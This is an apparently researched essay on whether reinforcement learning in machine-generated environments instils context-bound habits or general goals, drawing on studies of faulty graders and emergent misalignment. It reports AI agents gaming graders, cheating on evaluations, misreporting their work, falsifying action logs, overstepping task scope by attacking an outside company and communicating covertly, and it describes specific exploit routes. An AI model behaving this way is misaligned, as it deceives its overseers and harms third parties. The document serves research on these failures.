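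Other trained behaviours do carry over to new contexts. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning in a computer sandbox organised and checked their answers more, even when they later worked without it. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), an agent learned to use only the permissions it needed, under a long prompt that reminded it to do so. It completed 97.63% of tasks safely with that prompt and 97.39% with a one-line prompt, compared with 61.65% and 57.95% for the untrained model. The habit did not depend on the reminder, but this comparison changed only the prompt, so it does not show whether the habit carries over to other kinds of task.

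These experiments measure skills and behaviour, not goals. A shopping agent that fails after someone renames its actions may still be trying to buy the right item. The habits view predicts poor transfer, but an agent with a general goal would also fail where it lacked the necessary skill.

### What would spread from generated environments

Environments from one generator may share a recognizable style that nobody intended. For example, GPT-5 wrote all of Agent World Model's environments, and the agents reached every tool through the same two commands. If training produces habits tied to their context, what an agent learns in these environments, good or bad, may depend on such features being present. The trained model did not improve on one retested benchmark, which is consistent with this view but does not establish the cause.

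Similar wording between two environments is a poor guide to whether training in one will help in the other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in three others. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, transferred better to a simulated science laboratory than training in a simulated household did, although the household tasks resemble the laboratory tasks more closely. Training transferred better when the environment gave the agent more information to process and required more planning. Adding irrelevant details to the observations also helped. A habit may therefore depend more on the kind of processing a task requires than on the task's wording.

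If the instructions differ each time, the agent may learn a general habit of following them. If an agent trains equally often in 1,000 environments and succeeds equally often in each, a routine that works in only one contributes to 0.1% of the rewarded attempts. Reading the instruction and acting on it could contribute to nearly all of them. This only works if the agent needs the information in the instruction. If the task in every online shop during training is to cancel an order, the agent can learn to cancel orders without reading the request.

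### What pretraining changes

Unlike the CoinRun agents, a language-model agent usually receives a description of its task and has already learned many ways to respond from pretraining on human text. Pretraining therefore affects which behaviours the agent tries, and so which ones reward can strengthen.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that fixing just the first two tokens (pieces of text) of a pretrained model's answer can bring its performance close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Training that forced this opening reached comparable accuracy in fewer updates. Some of what looks like a new ability after training may therefore be an existing one that the model now uses more reliably.

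The same applies to following instructions. A maze agent with random weights has no general ability to do this, but a pretrained language model may follow an instruction on its first attempt. Reward can then strengthen that general behaviour before a narrow routine forms. Language models are therefore more likely to end up following instructions than the maze experiments alone would suggest.

Pretraining also teaches models about rewards, tests and graders. Turner's original argument assumed that agents would not think about reward early in training, so updates could not strengthen such thoughts. He later acknowledged that this assumption does not hold for language models. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task.

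### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith's counting argument is a reason to expect hidden long-term goals instead of habits, because many such goals would lead an agent to behave well in training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that by the same reasoning, neural networks should only memorise their training data. One network they cite learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible pairs. It generalised, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong.

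Some networks fit the training data but fail on other data. Researchers have produced them by explicitly rewarding that failure, but ordinary training usually avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible solutions does not show which one training will find.

They also doubt that a network will contain a goal as a separate part, with general machinery that could serve any other goal equally well. Such machinery would have to keep information that is useless for the network's tasks, so specialisation is more efficient. They think an agent learns "contextually-activated heuristics", and people may describe the resulting behaviour as a goal. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, far below Carlsmith's estimate.

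In the discussion of the essay, critics replied that a counting argument should give simpler goals more weight, and that it then no longer predicts memorisation. They also pointed out that a capable schemer could have almost any goal and still answer correctly in training. The essay's objection works against an argument that counts every goal equally, but whether a weighted argument succeeds depends on what training favours, which remains uncertain.

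The addition example is also a problem for the habits view, because the network learned a method that worked on new sums instead of memorising 992 separate answers. If training favours general rules in arithmetic, it may also favour one general way of handling tasks over many local routines. Belrose and Pope's criticism therefore weakens the case for hidden long-term goals more than it supports the habits view.

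### Capacity, reuse and reasoning about the score

One objection to context-tied habits is that a network has limited capacity and cannot store a separate response for every possible environment. This objection is strong if each habit needs its own machinery, but weaker if habits share skills such as reading and planning and differ only in what triggers them. The annotation experiment needed only 1,119 training questions to create one special response, but it did not test whether a model could hold thousands of such responses without interference.

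Training also favours mechanisms that are useful across many tasks. Turner accepts that a broad curriculum could strengthen reward-focused thinking across tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, while reinforcing each specialised routine only in its own setting. This supports the invariance argument, although doing the assigned task is also common to all those settings.

The brain may also learn less locally than shard theory suggests. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences on what people come to value. Language models may have a comparable top-down influence when they reason in words before acting. A model can reason about what the grader will check whether it is working in a shop, a repository or an environment it has never seen. If attempts that began with this reasoning earned more reward, training could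 strengthen it in all of these environments.

If episodes are long enough for an agent to try several actions and see their scores, training can also teach it to work out what earns reward within the episode and then do more of it. Even if the update rule strengthened only past computations, one of those computations would now be a search for reward. If every scored task triggers that search, the habit is hard to distinguish from a general goal of scoring well.

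### An observation that would separate the views

Suppose a model trained on generated repositories has learned to pass tests by altering them. Researchers could then vary the style of the environment separately from the opportunity to score:

| Test situation | Habit tied to the training style | General goal of scoring well |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like training, but the model believes nothing will be scored | Still alters the tests | Has no reason to alter the tests |
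| Looks unlike training, and the model knows what a checker will score | Behaves much as it did before training | Exploits the checker, even by a method it has never practised |

The unfamiliar environment gives clear evidence only if the model can exploit the checker there, which researchers could establish by asking it to. They would also need to test the model as it was before reinforcement learning, in case pretraining had already taught it to exploit checkers. A problem with the familiar environment is that the model may not believe that nothing will be scored. Even with these controls, a model might show both patterns to some degree. A later section covers misalignment that appears only in some contexts after reward hacking, which offers a partial test.

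## What the behaviour of frontier models shows

The leading laboratories probably train their models in more varied environments than any of the academic experiments above used, so general goal pursuit might appear in these models first. In 2026 several of these models broke the rules of their tasks, sometimes on a large scale. General goal pursuit could explain this, but so could two narrower tendencies. The models may pursue only a passing mark on whatever task they are given. Or training may have rewarded them for persistence, so that when they are stuck they keep trying new approaches, whether permitted or not.

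### What a clean test would need

A controlled test would train several copies of one base model with the same update rule and amount of computation, varying only the training environments. These could be few or many, similar or varied, and written by people or by a model. Researchers would then place each copy in environments unlike any used in training and record whether it pursued an unassigned objective or used forbidden means to pursue an assigned one. They would also test the base model to see what pretraining had contributed, and repeat each training run to check whether the differences were due to chance.

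A larger set of environments is likely to contain more faulty graders, so a model trained on it might learn to cheat because of those graders rather than the variety. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would need to give each copy of the model the same opportunity to earn reward by cheating. Varied training also makes models more capable, and so more likely to succeed when they attempt to misbehave, so researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes.

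No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier model. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of training environments from 1 to 256 but measured accuracy rather than safety. Shao and colleagues measured safety before and after self-play but did not vary the environments. The remaining evidence comes from incidents, outside evaluations and developers' accounts of their models.

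### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

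For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Cotra wrote the 2022 essay that predicted models would "play the training game".

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by permitted means. Agents had found other ways to produce the flag, but they had also read the benchmark's paper and believed a grader would check how they obtained it. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how this grader worked. They had a language model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive it found.

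| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, assigned the labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass by illegitimate means.

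The agents' behaviour fits score-seeking within the assigned task. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so agents that had it could have submitted it and passed, but many spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. If they had simply been in the habit of looking up answers, they would have stopped once they had the flag, so their beliefs about the grader must have affected what they did.

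Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated grader, and reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. An agent protecting a long-term goal from its developers would have had more reason to hide from people. The researchers caution that their search could have missed subtler deception.

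Other behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass the agent's own task. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help other agents. Many of them believed they had already lost their own chance of passing, so they had little to lose. But agents also made tools for others working on unrelated tasks. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group.

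This is the best evidence in the incident for general goal pursuit, since useful resources were one of the constant targets in the invariance argument. However, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". The apparent shared goal may therefore have come partly from training in teamwork.

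There is also clear evidence that the agents were persistent. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. Persistence can explain why agents with impossible tasks kept going, but not why so many of them studied the grader. The two tendencies probably worked together.

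The test conditions made an attack more likely. ExploitGym requires models to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. But the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A few refused to take part for that reason. The test conditions therefore help explain why the agents were attacking software, but they are a weaker explanation for why most ignored the limits.

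### What training had rewarded

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed that question separately, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. In the other, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface did not allow this. The agent gave itself wider control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

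This kind of probing became more common over at least part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The tasks in these examples had little in common with each other or with ExploitGym, which suggests the model had learned something more general than a trick for one kind of task. What it learned could have been a motive to get the required result by any available means, or a habit of exploring the surrounding system whenever the expected tools failed.

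In both training and the evaluation, agents could also reach the same internal service for downloading software packages. Some had begun leaving messages for each other there during training in May. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the messages, but agents soon found a way to leave new ones. A habit tied to that service would explain this even if the agents had no general goal.

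The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the training run, but the more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents had an official tool for working together. If so, the agents carried teamwork learned in one setting into settings where the developer had not allowed it. This would be evidence that trained behaviour can generalise, but teamwork is a way of working that could serve many different goals.

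The tendency to attack also depended heavily on context. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This result has several possible explanations. Training may leave habits tied to their context. The model may also have been following instructions, since the prompt for OpenAI's coding product encourages models to stay within bounds. Or it may have been seeking a high score and taken the prompt as a clue to what a grader would penalise.

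None of this isolates the effect of broad training. OpenAI did not compare the run with one that used fewer environments or more accurate graders, and it has not disclosed what share of the environments a model wrote. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations that try to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

### Cheating in a test of ability

GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated when it worked alone. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than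 in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts. If they count as failures, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. If they are left out, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

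Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved detected cheating. This fits score-seeking, and it also fits persistence if the model turned to cheating when a long task became difficult. It is weak evidence of a more general goal, because METR's tasks involve software, which is also common in training.

METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Its evaluation also focused more on ability than on alignment. OpenAI had the right to approve the published account, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

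### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

If broad training steadily strengthened general goal pursuit, we might expect newer models to overstep their instructions more often. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is mixed. OpenAI reports that it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite in one set of simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but did it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly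 forbidden it.

These tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that the targets were simulated. The percentages count completed attacks rather than attempts, so the increase may reflect greater hacking ability as well as greater willingness to attack.

Neither result shows what the training environments contributed. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. It also paused some of the model's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and strengthened its alignment training. With so many changes, comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of any one change.

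Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, at times using outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds a related improvement: the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task.

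Persistence explains this combination well. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may also teach it to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off of this kind. Score-seeking better explains the inaccurate accounts, since a model may earn more reward if its work looks complete. In the published descriptions, the model oversteps its limits to finish its task, so they provide little evidence of a wider goal.

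OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and train later models to behave correctly. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model for future versions. This suggests OpenAI thinks later training can fix the problem, though it does not show that later training caused it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as low. That risk depends on what the model can do and the safeguards around it as well as on its goals, so a low rating does not directly measure those goals.

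METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. If later models visibly misbehave much less, they may have better goals, or they may have learned to avoid detection. A model's written reasoning can help distinguish these explanations, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, even though the model does better on OpenAI's alignment tests.

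## Faulty graders in machine-generated environments

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that training had rewarded an agent for copying a software library it was supposed to recreate. People make mistakes like this when they write graders, and a generator can repeat them across thousands of environments that nobody reads. The view that adversarial environments teach the intended goal depends on the reward being right wherever that goal differs from other goals the agent could learn. The other two views differ on what happens when the reward is wrong, and on whether an agent that learns to exploit one grader will exploit others.

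### How a grader comes to reward the wrong thing

Suppose a language model writes an online shop and a task that requires the agent to cancel a customer's order. The table lists five ways the reward can go wrong.

| Fault | Example | Effect in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague task | The customer has two open orders, and the grader expects the agent to cancel a particular one | Rejects good work |
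| Weak test | The test checks that the order is cancelled, but not that the other orders are unchanged | Accepts bad work |
| Answer within reach | The agent can open a file that holds the expected final records | Accepts bad work |
| Lenient model judge | The judge relies on the agent's own report that it cancelled the order | Accepts bad work |
| Wrong reward code | The code looks for the status "canceled", but the shop records "cancelled" | Rejects good work |

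In a pipeline like Agent World Model, the same language model writes the task, the database and the grader. If the model gets a rule wrong, such as how cancellations work, the same mistake may appear in all three, and they will still be consistent with one another.

When a grader accepts bad work, a shortcut earns as much reward as doing the task. Rejecting good work also distorts training. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program, and five of the repairs are correct. The tests require a particular function name that the task description doesn't mention, and only one of the five correct repairs uses it. Under group relative policy optimization, that attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38. Training therefore discourages four correct repairs as strongly as the three wrong ones, and rewards a lucky guess about the name. If the tests reject every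 correct repair, only an attempt that exploits the grader can earn reward.

### Eureka and the revision of reward code

A language model can also revise its reward code based on the results of training an agent with it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to simulated robots. Its reward functions give a robot partial credit as it approaches a goal, because a robot rewarded only for complete success may succeed too rarely to learn. People find such functions hard to write. In a survey the paper cites, 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said the rewards they had designed were sub-optimal.

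Eureka works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code that defines the simulator's states and actions. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a robot controller with each candidate that runs.
3. A fixed fitness function, supplied with the benchmark, scores the controllers. For many tasks it records only success or failure.
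4. The system selects the candidate with the best score and summarises its training in text, including how each part of the reward changed over time.
5. GPT-4 uses this summary to write 16 revised versions, and the loop continues.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this loop and repeated the whole search five times, producing 400 candidates per task. Across 29 tasks with 10 robot types, Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the summary of each part of the reward, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

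In one published example, a reward for turning an object in a robot hand, revision corrected one fault and introduced another. The initial reward wrongly increased with the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip. The revised code reversed this and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from almost 0.2 just above the speed limit of 0.5 to about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The code runs without error, and the search does not select against the term unless it lowers the fitness score.

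Evolutionary revision can therefore catch code that crashes and rewards that lead to poor fitness scores, but not a mistake in the fitness function itself. Because the search keeps whichever candidate scores highest, it would favour a reward function that taught the robot to exploit such a mistake.

The fitness function may also leave out something people care about. To address this, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 revise the reward based on a person's written description of how a simulated humanoid's running should change. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward, but its gait was safer and more stable. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

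Eureka used a fitness function that people had written in advance. But a model that generates a whole environment often writes the final check too, so there may be no independent score to show that the reward is wrong.

### How common the faults are

Environments with fewer bugs can have more impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues used two language models to compare their Agent World Model environments with those from EnvScaler. GPT-5.1 flagged an average of 4.13 bugs per environment in Agent World Model and 1.82 in EnvScaler. Yet it classed 57% of EnvScaler's tasks as impossible because of bugs, about four times the share for Agent World Model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results showed the same pattern, with 47% for EnvScaler.

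These audits are imprecise, since Claude found 2.70 bugs per environment where GPT-5.1 found 4.13. The share of environments with at least one bug was higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 (89%) or an open Qwen model (100%) wrote them than when GPT-5 did.

AutoEnv, the pipeline for generating text-based games, provides a more direct measure of faulty rewards. Zhang and colleagues started with 100 themes, and 87 of them led to games that ran and reliably produced valid levels. In 22 of those games, the weaker of two language models consistently scored higher than the stronger one, which suggests that the rewards were close to random. This comparison is less likely to reveal an exploitable reward, because if finding the exploit takes skill, the stronger model will score higher and the game will pass.

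Of the 25 themes that people reviewed and edited before generation began, 80% led to a usable environment, compared with 60% of the 75 that a language model wrote alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to fewer inconsistent rules, which they trace to themes that were too abstract or redundant. A vague theme can therefore lead to a faulty reward several steps later.

Even careful human review leaves many faults. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs from real projects, before it was released. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported.

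The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation, such as an unmentioned function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required repairs to two others. Another 5.1% had other faults. In total, about 82 problems were flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

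In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that about 30% of the 731 public tasks had serious faults.

The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at problems that a model often failed, so it could readily find tests that reject good work. If a test accepts bad work, the model appears to succeed and the problem may never enter such an audit. The people who build and buy training environments worry more about tests that accept bad work. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. None of the audits above measures how often generated graders accept bad work, so it is unclear how common exploitable graders are.

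### What training on loopholes does to a model

A model that learns to exploit graders may also begin to misbehave where there is no grader. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

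In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the Anthropic experiment and their attempt to reproduce it. Anthropic's researchers first told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where the exploits worked. The models that learned to exploit the graders also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone did not produce this effect, which suggests that the later reward hacking was responsible.

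Preventing the reward hacking, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting each reduced the broader misalignment. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may use the exploit. The model still learns to use it, but doing so no longer means disobeying its instructions. If the broader misalignment comes from learning to disobey, permission should reduce it. But the method doesn't repair the grader, and the model still earns reward without doing the task. Developers also have to know or suspect that an exploit exists before they can permit it.

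Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, used four open models and a set of programming problems with three exploits. They generated about 70,000 documents describing the exploits and trained the models on these documents before reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then learned to exploit the graders, but OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved in two runs each. The last column is the average over all six tests, four of which the table does not show separately.

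| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Most of the highest average, from the first Olmo 7B run, comes from the colleague test. Without that test, the average would be 2.4%. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models the same way, but with the exploits disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The result for the smaller model was less certain because its comparison model had also become somewhat more misaligned.

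In another version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them. All four models learned to exploit the graders under most training settings, yet GPT-OSS-120B showed little increase in misalignment. When the researchers accidentally combined this prompt with the documents, three of the models became more misaligned than before, while GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned.

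In a separate 2026 experiment, researchers used neither the documents nor the hints. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments with exploitable graders. Both models discovered exploits on their own and tried them more often in some unfamiliar environments. But their scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed close to zero, except that Kimi occasionally failed the monitor test, as it had before training.

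### Why the results differ

The documents may explain part of the difference. They could lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a badly behaved character, whereas a model that discovers exploits one at a time may learn only a set of techniques. In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, training on the documents increased misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning. This contradicts Anthropic's result and means that reward hacking cannot account for all the misalignment in the open models. But the documents aren't necessary, because some Olmo models also became more misaligned when only the prompt described the exploits.

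The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS-120B had already been through OpenAI's training, and reward hacking had little effect on its wider behaviour in either follow-up. However, the researchers who used no documents made both of their models broadly misaligned by training them on examples of bad behaviour. Both models were therefore capable of emergent misalignment, even though reward hacking did not produce it.

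Golechha and colleagues suspect that a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which many training methods include, also weakened the effect. With a higher penalty, models more often used an exploit without mentioning it in their written reasoning. If a model uses an exploit without reasoning about it, training may reinforce something closer to a memorised routine, with less effect on behaviour elsewhere. The penalty can't explain the results of the experiment without documents, which didn't use one.

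The scoring and environments also differed. Golechha and colleagues revised Anthropic's tests so that gibberish and misread questions no longer counted as misalignment, which could lower the reported rates. Anthropic's production environments are private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment in them. The three experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results varied.

The experiment without documents tested the explanation behind inoculation prompting. Partway through training, the researchers added a prompt that strongly condemned reward hacking. The models' hacking fell briefly and then recovered, so training was now rewarding them for ignoring an explicit prohibition. Their scores on the misalignment tests did not rise, so learning to disobey one instruction did not lead to wider misbehaviour in these models. The researchers tested only about 50 training steps after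 the change, and a longer run might have a different result.

This experiment also partly tests whether reward hacking is a general goal or a habit tied to its context. In an unfamiliar maze environment, the trained models could search the files for the code that calculated the reward and exploit it. They usually exploited the code when they found it, but often they did not look for it. They attempted exploits much more often in software environments, which made up almost all of their training. This pattern fits a collection of context-tied habits better than a strong drive to score well everywhere. However, the models may have lacked the skill to search effectively, and a small penalty for long answers during training could have discouraged exploration.

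### Checks and their limits

A developer can test a grader by checking that it accepts a reference solution. The original repairs for SWE-bench Verified passed their tests, but many of those tests rejected other correct repairs. Testing several independently written solutions would be more likely to expose this fault. The developer can also check that the grader rejects an empty answer and some plausible wrong ones. Barber and Denain describe a related check called a blind solve, in which another person attempts the task without help to see whether it is possible.

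Hidden tests prevent an agent from writing code that handles only the cases it can see. But they make vague tasks harder, because the agent can't discover an unstated requirement by reading the tests. Hiding the tests also fails if the model already knows the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from some SWE-bench Verified problems. In one case, the hidden tests required an option that the task did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. Generators that build tasks from public repositories could have the same problem.

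In an adversarial review, a person or another model tries to earn the reward without doing the task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said this takes "many many iterations". The reviewer may still miss an exploit that the trained agent finds, especially if the agent is more capable or makes far more attempts. In the experiment without documents, the researchers designed one environment to resist simple exploits, but GPT-OSS-120B found a way to bypass the environment's test program entirely.

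Running a check repeatedly can reveal unstable results. Pu and colleagues' self-play experiments used a repeated run to keep unpredictable programs out of training. Wang and colleagues tested model judges on 100 attempts by an agent, having three language models each judge every attempt five times. The five verdicts were not unanimous in 9.2% of cases for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for the Qwen model.

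Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces random errors. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But verdicts from the same model are unlikely to be independent, and a judge that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer every time.

Combining different kinds of evidence can help with such consistent errors. Agent World Model paired database checks with a model judge, and the combination matched or outperformed either one alone on every benchmark, for all three model sizes. The judge cost about $1.80 per training step. Faulty tasks can cost much more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the company Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. A check could therefore save money even if it costs far more than generating the environment.

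## Difficulty filtering and the payoff of shortcuts

Many developers choose training tasks by how often the agent passes them, which is easy to measure even when they cannot check every grader. But this pass rate includes successes that exploit a faulty grader, so filtering by difficulty can also select for tasks with loopholes.

### Why trainers keep tasks the agent sometimes solves

Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. If the agent passes with probability p, the chance that all G attempts get the same score is

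p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, the chance that a group gives no signal is about 66% for a task the agent passes 5% of the time, and under 1% for one it passes half the time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this calculation to about 216,000 mathematics problems with known pass rates and found that 44% of groups of eight attempts would give no signal.

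Leaving out tasks that are too hard or too easy for the agent saves computation. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the agent never passes, since they may become learnable later. The same interviewee suggested discarding tasks once the pass rate reaches about 70%.

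Published recipes for difficulty filtering vary. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example that keeps tasks with pass rates between 25% and 75%. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the developers of that language model repeat the filter between training stages and remove tasks that have become too easy. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) treats the choice of questions as unsupervised environment design and adapts Sampling for Learnability, which favours questions with pass rates near one half.

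### How a filter can concentrate loopholes

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 candidate tasks, and the agent attempts each one 16 times. The developer keeps every task with at least one pass and at least one failure.

| Type of task | Candidates | Pass rate | Chance of mixed results | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Sometimes solved honestly | 200 | 30% | 99.7% | 199 |
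| Beyond the agent, with a loophole | 60 | 10% | 81.5% | 49 |
| Beyond the agent, with no loophole | 540 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Exploitable tasks make up 6% of the candidates but about 20% of those the filter keeps. The filter removes most of the sound tasks because the agent always or never passes them. When a task that is too hard has a loophole, the agent passes it on some attempts, so the filter keeps it.

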